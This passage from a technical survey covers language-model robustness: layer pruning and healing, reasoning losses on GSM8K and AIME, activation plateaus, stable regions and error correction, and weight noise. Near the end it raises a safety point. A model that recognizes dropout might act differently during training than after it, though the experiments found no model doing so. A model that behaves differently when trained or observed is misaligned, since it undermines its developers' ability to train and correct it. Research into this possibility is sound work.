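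Without healing, the loss on next-token prediction (the logarithm of perplexity) jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily through that point. A healed model can therefore predict ordinary text fairly well and still do no better than chance on exam questions.

The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, excluding the final one. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule, which keeps the last layer and deletes as many of the layers just before it as needed. Without healing, this rule did badly even when few layers were removed, but with healing it did almost as well as choosing layers by distance. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut, which is consistent with the small amount of training involved.

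They suggest that the MMLU curve may be flat because current training methods fail to make good use of the deeper layers, because the shallower layers store most of the model's knowledge, or both. To find out what the deeper layers are for, they tested Llama-2-70B on three more benchmarks. Its scores fell with even the smallest cuts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The curve stayed flat on a version of MMLU where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They take these results as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning, and that long answers alone don't cause the drop in scores.

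The evidence for that second part is thin. The intact model's MMLU score fell from about 69% to 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, so this was a poor test of whether a pruned model can still use a long chain of reasoning. The explanation also fits HellaSwag poorly, because this multiple-choice test needs no worked solution. A model picks the ending it finds most probable, so a general decline in next-token prediction may be enough to lower its score.

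### Written answers lose more than multiple choice

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, compared classification and generative tests directly. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models. To help each shortened model recover, they used QLoRA to train it on the intact model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, with layers chosen by Block Influence. The classification column averages seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and the generative column averages GSM8K, two coding tests and XSum.

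| Model | Classification | Generative | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% |

Part of the gap arises because random guessing scores 25% or 50% on the multiple-choice tests and close to zero on the others. With the guessing level subtracted from its scores before and after pruning, Llama kept about 83% of its classification ability instead of 90%, which is still well above 63%. The correction matters more for Qwen's MMLU score, which fell from about 74% to 40%. Qwen kept 55% of its raw score but only 31% of its margin over guessing. It had lost 7 of its 28 layers (25%), slightly more than the 20% at which the older Qwen models failed in Gromov and colleagues' experiments.

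The tasks also use different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having to write an answer from the effect of a harder question. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the questions the same and varied the scoring. They deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each damaged model on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops. Some of those drops may reflect answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge, but a user would get a bad answer in either case.

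Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The retrieval result is clear for Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had to find the value paired with a key, removing one of its first layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer hardly changed it. An older Llama model also lost accuracy when some middle layers were removed individually.

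Reasoning depends on more than the deep layers, even within the Qwen and Llama model families. In Qwen3-8B, the most damaging deletions lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 points, and the layers that stood out were 6, 23 and 35. Layer 35 is the last one, which many models need for any kind of output. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its steps, its most sensitive layers were the shallow and middle ones. The same was true of a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, although it scored higher overall and tolerated the loss of deeper layers slightly better.

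### How much training brings back

Shrestha and colleagues next tried to restore math ability. They pruned three models and retrained all the remaining weights on the intact models' own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, with eight solutions per problem. On the test problems, Llama rose from 0.9% immediately after pruning to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Wrong training solutions may have limited Mistral's recovery, since only 43% of its solutions were correct, but they can't explain most of the shortfall in Qwen and Llama, whose solutions were 94% and 86% correct.

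Models can recover more than these figures show. Shrestha and colleagues describe the GSM8K training as a favourable setting, but Llama did better in their main experiment, which used general instruction data and the more memory-efficient QLoRA. There it kept 75.8% of its GSM8K score, or about 60% accuracy. Mistral also did better with the general data. Training twice on solutions to the same few thousand problems may be too narrow for a model that has just lost a quarter of its layers.

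More training data improved some skills but not others. Training the pruned Qwen model on a million self-generated answers, about ten times as many as before, raised its GSM8K score from 33% to 54% of the original model's. But one of the two coding scores and the summarization score fell, so the generative average rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after the main recovery raised Qwen from 33% to 42% of its original score and Mistral from 40% to about 61%, though Mistral's accuracy fell sharply when the training went on too long.

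Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth received far more recovery training. Nvidia removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues then trained the published model further on self-generated answers so that it would follow instructions. It solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half as many as the original, and 15.3% of the problems in a coding test, about a third as many. The comparison with Shrestha and colleagues' own models is loose, because Nvidia removed twice as large a share of the layers and chose them differently. Nvidia also published this version before the later stages of maths, code and instruction training, after which it reported stronger results. Minitron's scores suggest that long imitation training may not be enough by itself, but they don't show how much a full training programme could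 restore.

Removing fewer layers did much less damage. Llama kept 86% of its generative score with two layers removed, 80% with three, 70% with six and 63% with eight. Removing eight made it generate text about 1.3 times as fast.

### Small changes over a long answer

Long answers give a damaged model more chances to go astray. Suppose a pruned model and the original agree on the top token at 95% of positions, and each always writes its top token. If every position were an independent draw with the same odds, the chance of an identical 200-token answer would be

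$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.00004$$

With 99% agreement it would be $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, or 13%.

Like the 20-token estimate for OLMo-2 7B, these figures assume that every token is equally likely to change, independently of the others, but changes actually cluster. If half of all answers were certain to stay the same and the other half had 90% agreement per token, the average would still be 95%, but about half of the answers would be identical. Uneven odds within an answer make it less likely to stay identical. If 180 tokens were certain to stay the same and 20 others each had a 50% chance, the average would also be 95%, but the whole answer would have about a one-in-a-million chance of staying identical.

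A different answer can be just as good, for example if it adds up the prices in another order. After the first changed token, the two models are continuing different texts, so a word-by-word comparison is no longer a good measure of quality.

Whether the answer is still correct depends on how often the model makes a mistake that it doesn't later fix. Suppose 5% of tokens change and one in a hundred of those changes is such a mistake, so each token has a 0.05% chance of introducing one. Under the same simplifying assumption, a 200-token solution has about a 90% chance of avoiding these mistakes, while an 8,000-token chain of reasoning has about a 2% chance.

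Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, are especially fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two of them, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, using Block Influence and two other methods. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined slowly as they removed more layers. But its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, fell sharply after they removed one layer and was near zero once they had removed a tenth of them.

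They also tested test-time scaling, the gain in accuracy that a model gets from more computation while it answers, with thinking budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved as the budget grew. With two or three of its 36 layers removed, its accuracy dropped and then barely rose with the budget. Removing a single layer from s1.1-7B badly impaired its scaling. Letting Qwen3-8B try each AIME24 problem up to 32 times still helped, but with two or more layers removed it stayed far below the intact model.

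The damaged models often got stuck repeating themselves. In one example, s1.1-7B with one layer missing found the right prime number for the first part of a problem, then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides the same difference. Changing how randomly the model picked its tokens, penalizing repetition, and fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions all failed to solve this. The larger set helped most when two or three layers were removed, but the gap to the intact model still widened as the thinking budget grew. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining on a much larger scale might restore the ability.

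The compounding calculation seems too simple when a pruned model gets stuck in loops. An intact reasoning model can correct its mistakes, so its errors don't have to accumulate. A pruned model that keeps rechecking the same case has lost some of this ability, and longer reasoning helps it little.

### Failures on a single token

To test whether pruned models struggle only with long answers, Shrestha and colleagues gave them questions with one-token answers. In one test, the questions were sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and the researchers checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. In another, the model had to supply the final closing bracket missing from each of 200 short Python expressions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with seven layers removed.

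| Task | Intact | Pruned | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first token only | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, free-form answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Missing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Writing out the answer made arithmetic harder at every stage, but the pruned model also often got the first token wrong. Across three model families, average first-token accuracy on arithmetic fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning, then recovered to 51.1%. Llama ended closer to its original accuracy than Qwen did, reaching 50% after recovery compared with 60% for the intact model. On closing brackets, 40% accuracy is not far above chance, because there are three kinds to choose from.

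These tests rule out answer length as the sole cause, but they don't show that arithmetic explains most of the failures on word problems. Shrestha and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the recovered one. Calculation errors in otherwise sound solutions rose from 14% to 23% of the wrong answers, while logic errors remained the most common, at 67% and 66%.

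The recovered model got about 71% of GSM8K problems wrong, though, against 11% for the intact model. If the sampled shares hold across all the wrong answers, errors of logic rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and pure calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. Roughly two-thirds of the additional failures were therefore errors of logic. The samples are small and an AI model assigned the labels, but the difference is large enough that losing arithmetic can't be the main reason this model fails at word problems.

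### Fewer layers or narrower ones

Width pruning shrinks a model by keeping every layer but making each one narrower. If the number of sequential steps matters for reasoning, width pruning should harm reasoning less than removing whole layers does. Men and colleagues concluded from their mostly multiple-choice results that models are more redundant in depth than in width.

*From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared removing whole layers (depth pruning) with making layers narrower (width pruning) on two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Depth pruning was generally better on classification tasks. With 20% of the parameters removed, the best depth-pruning method scored 69.0% and the best width-pruning method 66.7%, compared with 74.2% for the intact model. ShortGPT, another depth-pruning method, scored 66.4%,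 just below the best width-pruning method. On generation and reasoning tasks, width pruning reduced performance less.

This result would be expected if written reasoning needs more sequential steps than multiple choice does. However, the methods also differ in how they choose what to remove, and narrowing a layer, unlike deleting it, leaves part of its computation in place. The result is suggestive, but stronger evidence would have to come from models trained at different depths.

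Ding and colleagues also tested methods that choose which parts of the stack to skip for each token. The best of these, SkipGPT, skipped 60% of the attention and MLP steps on average and still scored 71.8% on the classification tasks. The best depth method that deleted the same 60% for every token scored 45.2%. A trained router can evidently process many tokens with few steps, but different tokens need different steps, so the model still needs most of its layers to be available. On long reasoning chains, the skipping methods were hard to train and kept less of the model's performance than permanent pruning did.

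The data used for pruning and recovery also made a large difference. Ding and colleagues compared general web text and ordinary instruction data with the data originally used to tune each model. At a 20% reduction, general data preserved simple skills but left scores near zero on the harder tasks, while the original data preserved much more. Some of the apparent loss from pruning may therefore come from using the wrong recovery data. Outsiders often can't check this because many developers of open-weight models don't release their training data.

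### The redundant layers change with the test and the repair

The layers that seem redundant can differ with the criterion used to find them, so redundancy may not be a property of the layers alone. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models with about 8 billion parameters each, choosing the layers with seven search methods and two criteria. One criterion was perplexity on web text, and the other was how clearly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. The layers chosen by perplexity were mostly next to each other in the middle-to-late part of the stack, while those chosen by the commonsense questions were more scattered.

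Choosing which layers to remove by perplexity or by accuracy on commonsense questions can produce models with similar accuracy but very different perplexity. Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B using the simplest search, which tests the removal of each layer alone and then deletes the layers whose removal did the least harm. The version chosen by perplexity had an average perplexity of 32 on three text collections and answered 54.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The version chosen by commonsense questions answered 53.3% correctly, but its perplexity was about 54,000. It had almost lost the ability to predict text, since a model that gave equal probability to every token in Qwen's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 150,000. By contrast, Gromov and colleagues' healed models predicted text reasonably well but scored at chance on MMLU.

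Kim and colleagues changed the criterion and the sample text together, so they can't tell which change affected the selection of layers to remove. The search method affected accuracy about as much as the criterion did, shifting the average score by up to 7.5 points, compared with 5.8 for the criterion.

The removable layers are usually in the middle-to-late part of the network, but this isn't true of all transformers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, and found that most of their removable layers were early in the part of the network that combines the different views.

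All these methods search with some shortcut, so better choices could have escaped them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, avoided that problem by grouping layers in pairs and testing every combination up to a limit, about 53,000 pruned models in all. Let $c(S)$ be the increase in loss from removing the set of groups $S$. For two groups $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

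$$c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

Removing two groups of layers that were close together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage faded to almost nothing when the groups were more than about ten layers apart. The exceptions were a few groups, usually the first ones, whose removal wrecks the model on its own. One possible explanation is that neighbouring layers do overlapping work, so the model can lose either one while the other remains. The extra damage persisted when Su and colleagues added back each missing layer's average update, so it comes from the lost computation and not from a missing constant.

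Because of this interaction, it is best to spread the deletions out if the model won't be repaired afterwards. When four or more groups were removed, the best set always consisted of two or three separate stretches, and the best single block had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. Methods that remove one block, like that of Gromov and colleagues, therefore miss the best choice when there is no repair.

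Repairing a model after removing layers reverses the advice on which layers to remove. Su and colleagues used ReplaceMe, which fits a linear map to replace each missing stretch of layers and folds the map into the weights of the layer before it. The method needs sample text but no training. With this repair, the best set to remove became a single block, or a block and one other stretch. One map can absorb the joint effect of neighbouring layers, including their interaction, whereas scattered deletions need several maps, each fitted as if the rest of the model were intact. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for the largest cuts they tested in three of the models.

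| | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 32 layers | Gemma-3-4B, 12 of 34 layers | Qwen3-14B, 8 of 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 13.7 | 32.0 | 15.0 |
| Best set without repair | 84.2 | 93.5 | 23.1 |
| The same set, then repaired | 44.1 | 64.1 | 25.6 |
| Block with the smallest cosine distance, repaired | 94.0 | 149.8 | 21.3 |
| Best set with repair | 35.1 | 51.9 | 19.1 |

Choosing blocks to remove by the cosine between their input and output, the idea behind both Block Influence and the angular distance, gave perplexities 11% to 189% above the best repaired set. Removing any six pairs of layers from Llama raised perplexity by a factor of at least about 6, or 2.6 after the linear repair. A better search therefore could not have found a harmless cut of that size, at least when layers are removed in pairs and harm is measured by perplexity. Training after the cut can recover more than the linear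 repair does, as Gromov and colleagues' healed models show, but the remaining layers then learn to do something new.

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, looked for redundancy by comparing the residual stream between all pairs of layers in each of 13 models. They found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones, mostly because models have far more non-adjacent pairs. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, 32 of the 35 adjacent pairs were highly similar (91%), compared with 114 of the 595 non-adjacent pairs (19%).

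Their pruning method did work better than ShortGPT's. They clustered the layers by similarity, kept the layer with the highest Block Influence in each cluster, and briefly retrained the model. With half the layers removed, perplexity was lower than with ShortGPT's choice of layers in 12 of the 13 models, though two of those differences were not statistically significant. In the other model, Mistral-7B, perplexity was 13% higher.

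## Adding noise to activations and weights

Deleting a layer disturbs the residual stream, but the size and direction of the disturbance depend on that layer's update. To test how large a disturbance a model can withstand, and whether its direction matters, researchers choose the size and direction themselves. They alter the stream at one point, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the later activations or the output change.

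### Turning an activation by a chosen angle

An activation here means the residual-stream vector $a$ at one token position after one layer. Sublayers read a normalized copy of the stream, so experimenters often keep the vector's length fixed and change only where it points. To turn $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, they remove the part of $d$ that lies along $a$, which leaves $d_\perp$, and compute

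$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

A turn of 20 degrees moves the tip of the vector by 35% of its length, and a turn of 40 degrees by 68%.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed activations in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They fed it ten-token snippets of web text and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer towards random directions. The KL divergence from the original prediction barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change straight away.

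The comparison with artificial activations matters more than the flat stretch, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance and its curve therefore starts flat for any smooth model. At 10 degrees, a purely quadratic curve would be at only a sixteenth of its 40-degree value. But quadratic growth can't explain why the flat stretch is longer for real activations than for artificial ones. The difference also appears in the plain distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't automatically start flat.

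### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between two real activations, $A$ and $B$, which two prompts produce after the first layer. They replaced the last token's activation with $A + t(B-A)$ and raised $t$ from 0 to 1. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". As $t$ rose, the final activation hardly changed, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the parts of the path where it hardly changed stable regions.

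For two prompts that were identical except for the last word, "mist" or "dust", the change was close to linear. The researchers take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region. However, they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows only that the change was steady. The total change could still be large.

To test the effect of scale, they used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. The curve was nearly straight in untrained OLMo models and steepened during training. This steepening levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Training may have formed new regions or sharpened the boundaries between existing ones. Two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space show boundaries sharpening, and a few may show regions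 splitting. Tao and colleagues' matched disturbances likewise moved Pythia-160M's output slightly less, on average, late in training.

The path between two unrelated prompts usually crosses only one boundary, and simple geometry may explain why. Suppose three activations are all a distance $D$ apart. The midpoint of the path between two of them is $0.5D$ from each but $0.87D$ from the third, so the path would enter the third activation's region only if that region extended much further than the other two.

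Stable regions are also far larger than polytopes, the pieces into which earlier researchers had divided activation space. Within a polytope, every on/off unit of a network keeps its setting. Hundreds or thousands of gates in Qwen2-0.5B's last MLP changed sign while the model's output crossed one boundary, so a single stable region must contain many polytopes. Janiak and colleagues describe this evidence about size as indirect. They also saw stable regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

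Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, investigated which part of the 36-layer GPT-2 Large produces the plateaus. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. They froze one type of sublayer at a time by fixing its output at its average over the whole path. Freezing attention made little difference, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus entirely. Normalization doesn't seem essential, because a version of the model fine-tuned without it gave almost the same curves.

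If the effect builds up over many layers, each layer needs to contribute only a little. For example, if each of 30 layers shrinks a small difference by 5% relative to the distance between the two prompts, about a fifth of it is left at the end ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). This may be one reason why models tolerate losing a middle layer better than losing one of the last layers, which has few or no layers after it to dampen the disturbance.

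### Why a model might need to correct errors

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Many researchers think a model represents each feature of a text, such as its language or the gender of a character, as a direction in the residual stream. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. A model could store more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

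Superposition causes interference between features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with an absent feature add up to a false reading of about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.036 = 0.36$. The errors can grow if later layers compute new features from such readings. In 2024 Kaarel Hänni and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a network computing in superposition must suppress this noise while letting real features through. It could do so, for example, by ignoring weak readings.

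Such a mechanism would produce plateaus because a random disturbance affects all features, but each only slightly. Turning an activation by 20 degrees towards a random direction typically changes its component along any given feature by about 1% of the activation's length, compared with 34% if the activation starts at right angles to the feature and turns directly towards it. Activations should therefore leave the plateau at a smaller angle when turned towards a feature than when turned in a random direction.

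Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by using the direction towards another real activation as a stand-in for a set of features. The output changed at smaller angles in these directions than in random ones. But Heimersheim later added a note to the report expressing less confidence in this result, since the choice of random directions for comparison might account for much of the difference.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, asked whether one can build a realistic activation out of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called latents, are commonly used to approximate a model's features. The researchers made synthetic activations by replacing the latents in a real activation with others.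 In one version, the replacements matched the originals only in how often they are active. In a more structured version, the replacements also preserved the original pattern of angles between the strongest latent and the rest.

They first pushed real activations towards various targets, including the synthetic activations, and recorded how far each had moved when the late layers changed fastest. The average distance was 20.6 when the target was another real activation, 21.7 for a structured synthetic one, 24.8 for the simpler synthetic version and 26.2 for a random point. Part of the gap between the two synthetic versions arose because the simpler targets were further away.

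Then they used the synthetic activations as starting points. Even the structured ones had weaker plateaus than real activations, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the gap. Combining latents with the right strengths and a few of the right angles therefore doesn't seem to reproduce all the structure of a real activation.

### Testing whether feature directions are special

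*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared perturbations along pairs of candidate feature directions with perturbations along mixtures of the two. If a model responds to each feature separately, a perturbation along a mixture should have to be larger before it has an effect, because it is only partly aligned with either feature.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took candidate directions from three sources. The first was contrastive directions, which are average differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The second was sparse-autoencoder latents, and the third was MELBO, a method that searches for the directions that change the later layers most. As controls they used random directions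 and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A stricter control averaged the differences between randomly paired activations, which is how a contrastive direction is made except that the pairs have no concept in common.

The main experiment rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the second-to-last layer's activation moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the later activation past a threshold. The experiment set this threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce.

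Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the breaking angles for two directions at right angles, and $\alpha(\varphi)$ the breaking angle for the mixture $\cos\varphi\,d_1 + \sin\varphi\,d_2$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$x^p + y^p = 1, \qquad x = \cos\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}, \qquad y = \sin\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}$$

This equation describes a superellipse. At $p = 2$ it is an ordinary ellipse, and only the total size of the disturbance matters once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. As $p$ increases, the curve approaches a rectangle, where each direction has an independent threshold.

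For the directions for wealth and gender, the best fit was $p = 2.40$. To see how large an effect that is, suppose the two directions are equally sensitive, so that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, and take an even mixture with $\varphi = 45°$. The two terms are then equal, and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

With $p = 2.4$, the ratio is 1.06, so if each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 21.2 degrees. If the thresholds were fully independent, the ratio would be 1.41 and the mixture would break the plateau at 28.9 degrees.

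The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The last column, calculated by applying the same formula to the medians, shows how much larger the sine of the breaking angle is for an even mixture.

| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ | Increase for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
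| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the contrastive test on five other open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and varied the layers, the threshold and the measure of change. The median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The MELBO result is the weakest because its interval only just excludes 2.

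An exponent above 2 matters for the theory because a response with $p = 2$ can single out at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and under superposition a model has more features than that. But the experiment doesn't show that these models have more features than dimensions. It used 33 contrastive directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions, and a model with fewer features than dimensions would also have an exponent above 2 if each feature had its own threshold.

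The exponent along a language model's real features may be higher than measured, because the candidates only approximate those features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this explanation on a toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the network's known features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The lower range is close to the values in language models, which makes the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require knowing a language model's true features. A high exponent also isn't a reliable sign of a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

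### Other explanations for plateaus

Plateaus by themselves have a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on superposition. A model that predicts text well has to respond in nearly the same way to many slightly different contexts, so small differences between activations can't matter much. This explains why training would favour plateaus, but not how the layers produce them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect a general learned robustness. They also raise the possibility that normal activations lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that later layers push activations that leave this surface back toward it. In that case the model could correct errors without relying on a fixed set of feature directions.

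Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs of such a pull in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. They passed circles of activations through a few layers to see where neighbouring points moved closer together and where they spread apart. Two real activations usually had a ridge between them where small differences grew, as at the boundary between two stable regions. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally had no such ridge.

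Real activations also grew moderately longer from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrank at first and then gradually began growing at the normal rate. Some return to normal would happen without any correction, because each layer adds its usual kind of output to the residual stream. The shrinking is harder to explain that way because it requires updates that point against the activation, and in thousands of dimensions an unrelated update would rarely do so strongly.

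Finlayson and colleagues then tested whether these basins affect what the model writes. Adding a fixed vector to Llama's activations on English text can make it continue in Chinese, a technique called steering. Instead of adding the vector at one fixed strength, they adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text unlike the text used to tune the fixed strength, this cut the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6%. On text from the same source as the tuning data, the share fell less, from 11.2% to 10.6%. The basins are evidently some guide to the model's behaviour, but steering with a well-chosen fixed strength works nearly as well.

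### When a small change flips the answer

Whether a disturbance changes an answer also depends on how close the decision was. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied natural disturbances by rewording questions. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of 500 MMLU questions correctly. Each of those 399 was then reworded in six ways, and the model answered 193 of the 2,394 new versions (8%) incorrectly.

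Hu and colleagues predicted these failures from three numbers: the correct option's lead in the original prompt, how far the rewording moved an intermediate activation, and the factor by which that distance grew over the next few layers. A randomly chosen failure got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success about 95% of the time, compared with 87% when they used the lead alone.

The direction of a change also matters. On a set of logical-reasoning questions, Hu and colleagues shifted the output of one late attention step from its value on the reworded question towards its value on the original. This repaired 16 of 37 failures caused by rewording. Random shifts of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts, and shifts taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 in 148, so the useful direction was mostly specific to the question. Many failures also depended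 on the order of the answer options, since 28 of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure did so under only one of four orderings.

### Noise that a model can locate

If an answer survives a disturbance, later layers might have removed the disturbance or not used it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, provide evidence on this from eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They gave each model two sentences and disturbed the attention and MLP outputs of one of them in every layer, with either Gaussian noise or dropout, which zeroes random entries and enlarges the rest to compensate. Then they asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. All the models reached around 80% accuracy or more at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%.

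The model might pick a disturbed sentence whatever the question, so Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy comprehension questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Every model had a range of noise strengths that influenced its answer about the perturbation but left at least 95% of its comprehension answers correct. For Qwen3-32B, this range was 18% to 54% dropout, so the model could lose about half the entries in every update for a sentence and still identify its topic.

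The models also detected perturbations well without a second sentence for comparison. When asked whether a single sentence had been perturbed, no model said yes for more than 12.6% of unperturbed sentences. At the highest strengths, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Distinguishing dropout from noise was harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B consistently got better at naming the type of perturbation as its strength increased.

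An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has erased the disturbance, since some trace of it reached the output when the question was about the disturbance. This doesn't rule out error correction, because the question's tokens can attend to the perturbed sentence in every layer and pick up the trace before later layers dampen it. Disturbing only the first third of the layers made the sentence slightly easier to locate, which would fit this explanation.

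The test of whether answers stayed intact was lenient. It required a single token in reply to a very easy question, and pruned models often pass such tests while failing longer or harder ones. It is also unknown how the models locate the noise. Olmo 3.1 32B could do so better than chance before any fine-tuning, and for most of the models Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out the explanation that they just pick the less probable sentence. They also point out a possible safety problem. Developers sometimes use dropout in training but not afterwards, so a model that recognized it could in principle behave differently while being trained, although the experiments don't show any model doing so.

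### Noise in the weights

Noise in an activation affects one computation, whereas noise in the weights alters how a layer processes every token. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text and has 40 layers in its language part. They wanted to compare its mistakes in naming pictures with those of people who had language difficulties after a stroke. In one layer at a time, they chose between 10% and 100% of the hidden units and changed each associated weight $w$ to

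$$w' = w(1+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even the mildest setting is severe for the weights it touches, as it reverses the sign of about 18% of them.

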